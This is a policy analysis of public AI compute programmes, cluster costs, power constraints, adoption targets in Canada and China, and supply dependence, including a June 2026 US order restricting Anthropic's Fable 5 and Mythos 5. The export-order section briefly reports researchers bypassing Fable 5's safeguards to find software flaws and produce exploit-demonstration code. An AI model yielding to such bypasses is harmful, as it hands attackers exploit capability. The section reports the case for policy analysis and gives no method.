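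The Compute Access Fund pays part of a small firm's computing bill and lets the firm choose its supplier. Its first round gave C$66 million to 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each (Government of Canada, 2026). Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* that the government added C$700 million in November 2026, bringing the fund to C$1 billion, and aimed the next call at health and life sciences.

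The new terms also favour domestic suppliers more. The fund originally paid two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and half the cost of foreign ones, according to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*. It now pays 80 per cent if the firm buys from a "sovereign" provider, according to Nichols's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). Under the old terms, a Canadian provider could charge 1.5 times the foreign price and still cost the firm the same. If the foreign rate has stayed at half, the new terms raise that to 2.5 times. Canadian cloud companies could therefore capture some of the subsidy by raising their prices. The government may think domestic capacity is worth the premium, but it should publish the prices recipients pay so that others can judge.

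Europe is planning on a larger scale. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders of plans for seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, at a total cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That is an average of about €4.3 billion each. The Commission has designed them as partnerships with private investors, so companies will need to share the cost. Governments will also need to agree on locations.

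China's government coordinates computing power across the country. It has directed data centres towards western regions with cheaper land and power, and wants to link them into a national network that customers elsewhere can use. But because many of China's domestic chips are incompatible, developers can use less computing power than the network's total capacity suggests. The government also reportedly plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies (Arcesati, *China’s next five-year bet on AI*). Britain is spending roughly a fiftieth of that, £1.1 billion, on its chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026).

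| Programme | Money | Results by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NAIRR (US)** | $35 million over five years for operations; partners supply most resources | About 900 research teams and educators reached | Partners can withdraw capacity |
| **Genesis Mission (US)** | Over $5 billion in federal commitments, partly existing money | 297 projects chosen | Congress decides funding each year |
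| **Federal sites (US)** | Mainly public land; private construction money | Private partners chosen for several sites | No completed data centres |
| **Supercomputer (Canada)** | Up to about C$890 million over seven years | Applications invited | Funding ends in 2033 |
| **Compute Access Fund (Canada)** | C$1 billion | 44 projects in the first round | May raise domestic prices |
| **Gigafactories (EU)** | About €30 billion, public and private | Still planned | Depends on private partners |
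| **Compute network (China)** | No clear total | Large capacity in place | Incompatible chips and software |

NAIRR has the best record of these programmes relative to its cost, but it could not grow much without more donations or a budget for its own machines. A country that wants dependable capacity will have to pay for a cluster, and the total cost will be higher than the purchase price.

### What a public cluster costs over ten years

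Suppose a government builds a cluster of 20,000 accelerators. This is about the size of Lux and Equinox combined, two Genesis supercomputers that Lockwood puts at 10,000 GPUs each. Large buyers negotiate in private, so the prices here are round assumptions for late 2026:

- Each accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of servers, networking and storage.
- Each draws 2 kilowatts on average, including cooling, and runs all year.
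- Electricity costs $90 per megawatt-hour.
- The building, with its cooling and electrical equipment, costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts the decade.
- Staff, maintenance and software cost 5 per cent of the hardware price each year.
- After five years the government replaces the hardware with the same number of newer accelerators at the same price.

The estimate leaves out inflation, interest, land, new power lines and any resale value.

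The hardware costs $1 billion for 20,000 units at $50,000 each. At 2 kilowatts per unit, it draws 40 megawatts. Running it continuously for a year takes 350,400 megawatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $31.5 million.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and related hardware | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Building | 480 | 0 | 480 |
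| Electricity | 158 | 158 | 315 |
| Staff, maintenance and software | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **Total** | **1,888** | **1,408** | **3,295** |

(Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Hardware makes up about 61 per cent of the ten-year bill and electricity just under 10 per cent. Even if accelerators cost $35,000 and the price of electricity doubled, the government would still spend more than twice as much on hardware as on electricity.

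A one-off grant of $1.9 billion would pay for the first five years. The government would then own a good building, a valuable grid connection and a set of ageing chips, and would need another $1.4 billion to continue. A government that wants capacity for a decade should therefore budget about $330 million a year, and set the date of the second purchase when it approves the first.

The five-year lifespan is also an assumption. A planning timeline from the Department of Energy (2026) includes a sixth year of operation for Frontier, one of its largest supercomputers. Running the cluster for seven years would lower the hardware cost from $200 million to about $143 million a year. Older chips are still useful for teaching, smaller models and much of science, but they are less useful for studying frontier models, whose developers will have moved on to newer hardware. A government could keep part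 of the old cluster for routine work and replace the rest, if it has enough electricity for both.

Under the same assumptions, Canada's C$890 million (about US$640 million at C$1.39 to the US dollar) could build a cluster of roughly 6,000 accelerators and run it for seven years without replacing any. The funding would end in March 2033, a year before Canada's main target for business adoption falls due. The budgets for Europe's gigafactories also look tight. Under the Commission's 2025 plan, each would have around 100,000 advanced chips. At $50,000 per chip, the hardware would cost $5 billion, or about €4.3 billion at $1.16 to the euro. That equals the entire average budget for a gigafactory, before any spending on buildings or power.

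Even a cluster of 20,000 accelerators would have only about 0.3 per cent of the world's total compute in Stanford's 2026 index, if each accelerator is equal to 2.3 of the older Nvidia H100 chips. It could support hundreds of research teams, but it could not compete with the largest companies in training frontier models. A country can also get most of the research benefit without owning a cluster outright, as NAIRR shows.

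### Why electricity sets the pace

Electricity is a modest part of a data centre's cost, but the chips can't run without it. If the example cluster's chips arrived a year before its grid connection, the government would lose a fifth of their working life, worth $200 million, or more than six times the annual electricity bill. It would be worth paying much more for power that was available on time.

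Power systems take longer to build than data centres. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. It also found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. New power stations also face long waits. According to *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024), a typical American plant finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

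At Paducah, for example, the Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031. Chips bought when the department asked for offers would be due for replacement around the time the campus was complete. The site already has transmission capacity, water and fibre connections, and NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage there. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

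Faster permits can shorten part of the wait. The US government has extended FAST-41 to data centres. The programme coordinates federal permits and publishes timetables for them. Two projects have joined, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet that they are getting permits sooner. Federal permits also do not resolve local objections, secure state approval of power contracts or fix a shortage of transformers. The Department of Energy took 15 months after listing the Savannah River site to choose a company to negotiate with.

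Other measures deal with the grid itself. The Department of Energy has offered about $1.9 billion for upgrades such as reconductoring, which replaces the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power and avoids some of the land disputes that delay new lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. By August 2026, neither step had measurably added capacity or shortened waits. The White House also requested $3.5 billion in 2027 funding for power stations that can run around the clock.

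Canada faces the same problem on a different timescale. The Labrador programme would add 14,000 megawatts, far more than the 5,500 megawatts of commercial AI compute the country is expected to need by 2030. But dams and long transmission lines are slow to build, and homes, factories and vehicles will need electricity too, so the programme is unlikely to do much to meet AI demand by 2030. It could matter a great deal in the second half of a ten-year strategy if the government keeps to it.

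Officials planning a public cluster should secure the site and grid connection first and order the chips as late as possible. Unlike a gigawatt campus, a 40-megawatt cluster is small enough to fit on some old industrial sites. Because researchers can pause many computing jobs for a few hours, a public operator could offer to cut its power use when the grid is under strain in return for an earlier connection. A hospital or a bank would find that much harder to offer.

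### If private investment falls

Most of the capacity in these strategies depends on private capital, which is currently plentiful. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to the 2026 AI Index. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. That sum is more than 16 times the total federal commitments to the Genesis Mission.

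Stock market investors have been less confident. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and shares fell again on 4 December.

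When share prices fall, a company with large profits from advertising or cloud services can keep building, while one that relies on new shares or loans may have to stop. Lenders are also becoming more involved. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements for platforms that would finance computing equipment as an investment. A lender who accepts chips as security needs repayment within about five years, because the chips may be worth very little after that. If demand for compute falls sooner, borrowers could default, leaving lenders with equipment that few people want.

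A contraction in private AI investment would quickly affect public programmes. Companies could reduce the compute and model access they have promised to Genesis and NAIRR. Canada expects private capital to pay for much of the 850 megawatts in its proposed partnerships, and its 2026 budget proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). If the investors withdrew, ministers would have to choose between missing the target and taking on more of the cost.

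A government can prepare for a fall in private investment while investment is still strong. It should know which of its targets depend on private money, and how much capacity would remain if half of that money disappeared. Contracts for public land should let the state take back the site and its grid connection if a developer stops building. Developers should also pay deposits for grid upgrades, so that households do not pay for power lines to data centres that are never built. Where a government promises to be a data centre's main customer, it needs the right to renegotiate, because otherwise it could spend years paying boom prices after compute has become cheap.

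A contraction would also be a good time to buy. Chip and cloud prices would probably fall, and companies would lay off skilled staff. A government that had set aside money for its second hardware purchase could buy early and hire researchers it could not previously afford. It should be more careful about buying unfinished data centres or rescuing their owners. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, buyers could use the surplus fibre-optic cable for decades, but surplus chips would be obsolete within a few years. Grid connections and power stations would last much longer and would probably be the better purchase.

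Budgets for research and for training researchers need the most protection, because cuts to them are hard to reverse. A government can order new accelerators within a year or two, but a doctoral student takes around five years to train, and a research group that breaks up may never re-form.

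## Getting businesses and public services to use AI

Research grants and data centres make a country richer only if organisations outside the AI industry use the results. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the spread of general-purpose technologies through the whole economy has mattered more than invention in deciding which great powers rose. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. In Ding's account, countries that spread them widely gained lasting economic power even when someone else had invented them.

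### The case for spreading AI, and the reply

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts Ding's main cases, which come from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain led because it mechanised many industries. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but American firms spread machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes much more widely. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Japan is the most useful test, because a theory based on leading industries would have predicted that Japan would overtake the United States.

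In Ding's theory, a new technology spreads through an economy when institutions teach people the skills to use it. Britain had mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and trade associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. By the third industrial revolution, universities offered computer science degrees. For AI, the theory suggests that a country needs thousands of competent engineers in insurance, farming and hospitals more than a few more famous researchers. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train these engineers.

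The reviewers accept much of this history but doubt that it can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that the benefits arrive decades later, after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions work before looking at which countries succeeded. David Kang argues that Japan was too small to catch up. Ding answers Kang fairly well by pointing out that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, and that China's is now at about 65 per cent. He concedes more to Wei and Solingen, agreeing that the form of the institutions changed each time. The history therefore supports broad technical training but doesn't show which courses a government should fund.

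A more basic objection is that AI may be able to speed up its own development, which electricity never did. The country that invented it could then pull ahead before others had time to copy it. Suppose two economies follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, the leader stays 3 per cent larger. If AI raised growth to 100 per cent a year, the same one-year lead would make the leader twice as large as the other. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the leading country could outgrow all the others combined, but only if it tried hard to.

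Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing economies that differ in their technology, their use of it, and their hardware. Across thousands of simulations, some early leads faded as the follower imitated and invested, while others grew into lasting dominance. Self-improving AI was enough to produce dominance, but it wasn't necessary. Wide use of AI could also produce it, because firms learn from using AI and reinvest what they earn. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and operates reliably, so its results show what could happen but are weak evidence of how likely it is.

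Sytsma and Ding therefore both give governments reasons to promote adoption, but they disagree about how much a lead at the frontier is worth. That disagreement matters most to the United States and China. For a middle power like Canada, adoption is the best option under either theory. But if inventors take most of the gains, Canada could adopt AI successfully, become richer and still fall further behind.

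### What the adoption targets count

China's targets may be less ambitious than they look next to Canada's, because the two governments are counting different things. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The devices include cars, phones, computers, home appliances and wearables, so someone who buys a new phone might raise the figure without working any differently. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney points out that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure penetration.

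Arcesati, a China analyst at the research institute MERICS, interprets the vaguer 2035 goal as AI being used everywhere, and the earlier percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **China, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030** | Smart devices and AI agents; no published method |
| **China, over 80% (December 2026)** | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries |
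| **China, over 30% (December 2026)** | Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI |
| **China, 42.8% (December 2025)** | People who use generative AI |
| **Canada, 19.2% (spring 2026)** | Businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year |
| **Canada, 60% by 2034** | Businesses that have "adopted AI tools" |

Two Chinese ministries published very different figures for AI adoption in the same week. The state planning commission put AI penetration in key industries above 80 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). An industry ministry official put adoption among larger manufacturers just above 30 per cent, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both could be right if an industry counts as penetrated once some of its firms use AI. The 42.8 per cent adoption rate in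 Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) covers individual users, 602 million of them, so it is little guide to adoption by firms.

The manufacturing figure is the closest to Canada's measure, though it leaves out small firms and services. China's 2017 plan set a production goal of 1 trillion yuan for its core AI industry by 2030, and the industry has already reached 1.2 trillion, according to Global Times.

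Canada's starting figure of 12 per cent covers firms that use AI to make goods or deliver services, but the government describes its 2034 target as firms having "adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI, so if officials counted an occasional chatbot query as adoption, they could come close to the target without changing much. They should commit now to using the survey question behind the 12 per cent figure again in 2034.

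### Can Canada reach 60 per cent?

For the share of firms using AI to rise from 12 per cent in 2025 to 60 per cent in 2034, it has to grow by about 19.6 per cent a year (12 × 1.196⁹ ≈ 60).

That calculation puts the largest increases at the end, when only the most reluctant firms are left. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The odds of use, which are the number of firms that use AI divided by the number that do not, are a better guide to this pattern. At 12 per cent the odds are 12/88, or 0.136, and at 60 per cent they are 60/40, or 1.5. The odds must rise elevenfold, or by about 31 per cent a year.

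| Year | Share of firms at 19.6% annual growth | Share if the odds grow 31% a year | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| 2026 | 14.3% | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| 2028 | 20.5% | 23.3% | |
| 2030 | 29.3% | 34.1% | |
| 2032 | 42.0% | 46.8% | |
| 2034 | 60.0% | 60.0% | |

Canada is ahead of both paths so far. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 6.1 per cent in 2024, 12.2 per cent in 2025 and 19.2 per cent in 2026. The odds of a business using AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, then rose by 71 per cent the following year. They now need to grow by only about 26 per cent a year, so the government could reach its target early even if growth slows considerably.

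Raising adoption will get harder later, because 40 per cent of businesses in the same survey said that AI was not relevant to them. If none of them changed their minds, every other firm in the country would have to use AI for adoption to reach 60 per cent. AI use is at 42.3 per cent in information and cultural industries and 40.4 per cent in finance, but only 9.2 per cent in construction and 4.5 per cent in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Agriculture is one of the government's five priority sectors. AI use is also lower in the countryside, at 9.9 per cent of firms against 21 per cent in cities.

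### Which measures raise use and productivity

Canada and China use broadly similar instruments, although China relies more on shared test sites and Canada more on finance for individual firms.

| Instrument | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Free basic courses; materials for 1 million students | AI education at every level; training for workers |
| **Small firms** | C$500 million in financing and C$500 million through regional agencies | Cheaper computing power |
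| **Public procurement** | Faster federal purchasing; technical specialists on fellowships | State purchases of computing services |
| **Data access** | C$200 million for two health data programmes | National and sector-specific datasets |
| **Sector programmes** | C$200 million health mission, with others to follow | Over 30 pilot bases; plans for each industry |

Pilot bases let firms try out AI before committing to it. Xinhua reports that one in Jinan will run 20 demonstration projects in industrial software for other companies to copy. Changing the rules can also help where a product would otherwise be illegal. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang credits China's controlled trial zones with helping robotaxis reach more than 20 cities, compared with six in the United States.

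Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (Jiang Li and Huju Liu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what makes firms adopt AI. It links technology surveys from 2019 and 2021 to business records. Firms that already analysed their data were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms that did not. The difference was 8.1 points for firms with advanced robots, 3 points for those that trained staff in information technology and 2.8 points for those that used cloud computing.

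Li and Liu then found that firms with AI produced 16.8 per cent more per unit of labour than firms without it, after allowing for industry, size, age and similar characteristics. The gap fell to 10.2 per cent when they also allowed for each firm's productivity before adoption. When they added research, data analysis, robots, cloud computing and training, it fell to 5.1 per cent, which was not statistically different from zero. Much of the original gap apparently arose because better-run firms were more likely to adopt AI.

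The surveys behind this result predate ChatGPT, and the last step removes part of AI's real effect if AI raises output by making a firm's data and training more useful. Still, the result should worry a government that plans to pay for AI subscriptions and little else, because adoption could rise while productivity hardly moved.

Canada's spending also does not fully match the obstacles that businesses report. According to the Government of Canada, 78 per cent of firms without AI do not see how it would improve what they sell. Only 10.6 per cent of businesses told Statistics Canada that cost limited their use, fewer than the 13.4 per cent that cited cyber security or privacy. Demonstrations and practical advice therefore seem a better starting point than loans for most firms. Loans may be more useful to firms with 20 to 99 employees, of which 15.1 per cent cited cost. Among firms using AI,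 the smallest were the least likely to have trained their staff (24 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent of the largest).

All of this evidence is correlational, but Canada could get better evidence cheaply. When a programme has more qualified applicants than it can fund, officials could choose recipients by lottery and compare the output of funded and unfunded applicants three years later.

Public services need a different approach because they don't face competitors that force them to improve. Government can act as an early customer, which also helps domestic suppliers, but it needs staff who can tell whether a product works. Jenkins, an open-source tool that writes up doctors' notes, is a promising example. Hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use it, and the Government of Canada credits it with letting them see up to 20 per cent more patients per shift. A hospital deciding whether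 to adopt it would need to know the average gain as well as the maximum, and whether the notes were accurate.

### How much productivity could rise

Economists disagree widely about the national gain. Statistics Canada cites three estimates, all covering about a decade:

- Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, to rise by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent in total.
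- OECD researchers (2025) expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year to the growth of Canadian labour productivity, which compounds to roughly 4 to 12 per cent.
- Goldman Sachs (2023) expects up to 1.5 points a year in the United States, or about 16 per cent.

Acemoglu's measure is narrower than the other two, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The rest comes mostly from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over profitably and how soon firms reorganise around it. All three estimates are older than the current models, which can do much more, so the low ones now seem to underestimate what AI can do, though they may still be right about how slowly firms change. Wyonch (2026), in *From Hype to Output*, a study for Canada's C.D. Howe Institute, expects modest gains at first, while firms experiment and invest in data, skills and new ways of working.

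The Canadian government hopes to help raise GDP by 3 per cent through higher labour productivity. That is plausible on the OECD's figures but not achievable on Acemoglu's, so a finance minister should not spend the expected tax revenue in advance.

### Jobs and public trust

Workers who expect AI to cost them their jobs have good reason to resist it, or to keep quiet about the time it saves them. AI had not caused mass job losses in Canadian firms by 2025. Nearly 90 per cent of businesses using AI said their number of employees had not changed, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*.

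That is only partly reassuring, because Statistics Canada collected the answers in April and May 2025, before AI agents became as capable as they are now. A firm can also keep its headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners, and the survey would miss jobs lost at a competitor that closed. Statistics Canada itself still describes the effect on employment as unclear. A government that wants an early warning should track vacancies and youth hiring by occupation.

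The Canadian government expects adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and plans up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people. Those jobs may not go to the people who lose theirs, so help for mid-career workers matters more to public consent than the net number of jobs. So far the government has promised in its strategy to assess existing training for these workers and expand the training employers offer. China's government wants to use AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, such as in mines. This seems sensible, since people are less likely to object when a machine takes over work they don't want to do.

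Canadians are wary of AI. In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that the Government of Canada cites, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for training and literacy. Only 24 per cent of Canadians had received any AI training. Thirty-four per cent thought AI was good for society, 36 per cent thought it was harmful, and half considered it a threat to humanity.

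The government concludes that low trust in AI and low AI literacy are the main constraints on adoption. The evidence for this is mixed. Wyonch points out that Canadians are among the world's most frequent users of generative AI. Distrust has therefore not stopped them from using it privately. Firms mostly say they see no use for it.

Trust probably matters more in public services than in business, because a customer can leave a bank whose chatbot makes mistakes, but a benefits claimant can't choose another government. One wrongful automated decision could set back adoption across a department. Citizens need to know when AI has influenced a decision and how to get a person to review it. The strategy promises human oversight of important decisions and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. Both will help only if the products deserve the trust, so independent testing would be more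 useful than an advertising campaign.

### How fast adoption increases exposure

Each organisation that adopts AI adds a system that can fail or that an attacker can turn against it. The damage grows when many organisations rely on the same supplier. Suppose half of the firms that use AI depend on one provider. An outage at that provider would disrupt 6 per cent of the country's firms if 12 per cent use AI, and 30 per cent if 60 per cent do.

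Firms are also giving AI more responsibility. Among Canadian businesses that use AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7 to 13.7 per cent in a year. That is an increase from about 0.7 to 2.6 per cent of all businesses. An error in such a system can do harm before anyone notices it, whereas a person usually reads an AI-drafted letter before sending it.

Small firms worry least about the security risks of using AI. Only 11.6 per cent of firms with one to four employees told Statistics Canada that security or privacy concerns limited their use of AI, compared with 30 per cent of firms with 100 or more. This is probably because small firms have nobody whose job is to think about security, rather than because they are safer. They are also the firms that Canada's adoption programmes focus most on reaching.

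China faces a similar trade-off over cloud computing. Its organisations use the cloud much less than American ones, about 28 per cent against 60 per cent, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in the DigiChina forum. Beijing wants to move more of them onto large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud, which use scarce chips more efficiently but concentrate risk. Mei Danowski, a cyber security analyst, notes in the same forum that the new five-year plan is the first to include backup and disaster recovery systems.

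Canada could build similar protection into its subsidies. It could require firms that receive public money for AI to keep a working manual procedure for essential tasks, limit what the system can do without approval, and report serious failures. For a bakery that uses AI to plan its orders, a page of instructions would be enough. A hospital or a water company should have to show, in a drill, that it can operate for several days without the system.

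## Choosing what to build at home, buy abroad and withhold from rivals

A hospital that can work for several days without its AI system can survive a short outage, but not the permanent loss of a supplier. Governments have to decide in advance which foreign suppliers to replace, which to back up, and which risks to accept. The United States, as the leading supplier, also has to decide which products to keep from other countries.

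### Testing each layer

A government can ask the same four questions about every layer of the AI stack:

- How likely is the country to lose access in a given year?
- What would each month without access cost?
- How many months would it take to find a replacement?
- What would a domestic alternative cost each year?

Multiplying the first three answers gives the expected yearly loss. A backup is worth buying if it reduces that loss by more than it costs.

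The example below uses Britain. Its figures are invented to show the method, and officials would need to replace them with estimates from the organisations that run essential services.

| | Chips | Cloud services | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of loss in a year** | 2% | 0.5% | 20% |
| **Cost per month** | £300 million | £4 billion | £150 million |
| **Months to replace** | 36 | 18 | 2 |
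| **Expected loss per year** | £216 million | £360 million | £60 million |
| **Full domestic alternative, per year** | £2 billion | £5 billion | £1 billion |
| **Partial backup** | Spare public computing capacity | British-run copies of essential services | Open-weight models on British machines |
| **Cost of backup, per year** | £80 million | £150 million | £30 million |
| **Loss it prevents, per year** | £108 million | £180 million | £45 million |

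Chips already in Britain would keep working after a ban on new ones, so the damage would build up slowly. An American embargo on Britain is hard to imagine, but a war or blockade around Taiwan is more plausible and would leave Britain competing with every other country for the same few chips.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer in a day, leaving it without access to payrolls, payments and medical records. This is very unlikely, partly because the provider would lose a large market, but moving a big organisation's systems elsewhere can take more than a year. Access to frontier models is easier to lose, but an organisation that has already tested another model may be able to switch within days.

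In each layer of this example, a full domestic alternative costs between nine and 17 times the expected loss. All three partial backups prevent more in losses than they cost, but some only narrowly. If the chance of losing cloud services were 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5, the cloud backup would prevent £144 million of losses a year, less than its £150 million cost.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst case is. Losing cloud services for 18 months would cost £72 billion, and the chance of it happening at least once in ten years is about 5 per cent. A government could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid this risk, just as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

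### The American restriction of June 2026

Governments first saw how a country might lose access to a frontier model in June 2026. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Both run on the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

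The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic says it followed a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. In the letter containing the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic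 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also describes a report, from a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government's account gives little detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on an official evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve this kind of letter, although they would review an ordinary export licence.

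The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, but Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, said neither model still needed an export licence. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

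Anthropic made concessions too. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models so that officials could test them before release.

The legal basis for the order was weak. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that users receive answers from the model but never see its weights or code. A customer with employees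 in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

The evidence of harm abroad is mostly statements by politicians. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British MP who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The commercial damage was probably modest, since the interruption was short and many other models were available.

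IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe, since Americans lost access too. That seems right, but it isn't reassuring for allies. A country can avoid deliberate punishment by staying on good terms with Washington, but that did not protect anyone from this order, which addressed a different problem.

It could happen again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not cooperate with the government before releasing a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

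### What a middle power can own

*Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), argues that frontier models are becoming part of cyber defence and that a foreign government can now withdraw them within days. Attackers would still have open-weight models and commercial accounts opened under false pretences. A country's defenders could therefore lose access to frontier models while attackers still had AI that was nearly as good.

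They do not conclude that every country should build a frontier model. They expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips already costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A country that built a frontier model would soon have to pay for another to keep up. It could instead match last year's model fairly cheaply, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

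Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper ways to gain independence. Domestically controlled machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Testing models and training people to run them would cost tens of millions a year. These estimates are rough, and some come from consultancies and trade publications, but they are far below the cost of competing at the frontier.

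The weakest part of the argument is its claim about how much defenders lose without the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. For a country with little money, fixing those would do more good than buying AI. They reply that the danger will grow as models improve, which is plausible, and that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. Kessler's testimony supports the second point.

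### Five ways to reduce dependence

| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic champion** | Foreign suppliers withdraw for years | Expensive, and a foreign company may buy it |
| **Open-weight models** | A closed model disappears suddenly | Usually behind the frontier |
| **Stockpiled compute** | New chips stop arriving | Chips lose value quickly |
| **Pooled allied capacity** | One country cannot afford enough alone | Members may disagree about who comes first |
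| **Guaranteed access** | The leader restricts exports for reasons unrelated to the buyer | The leader can break its promise |

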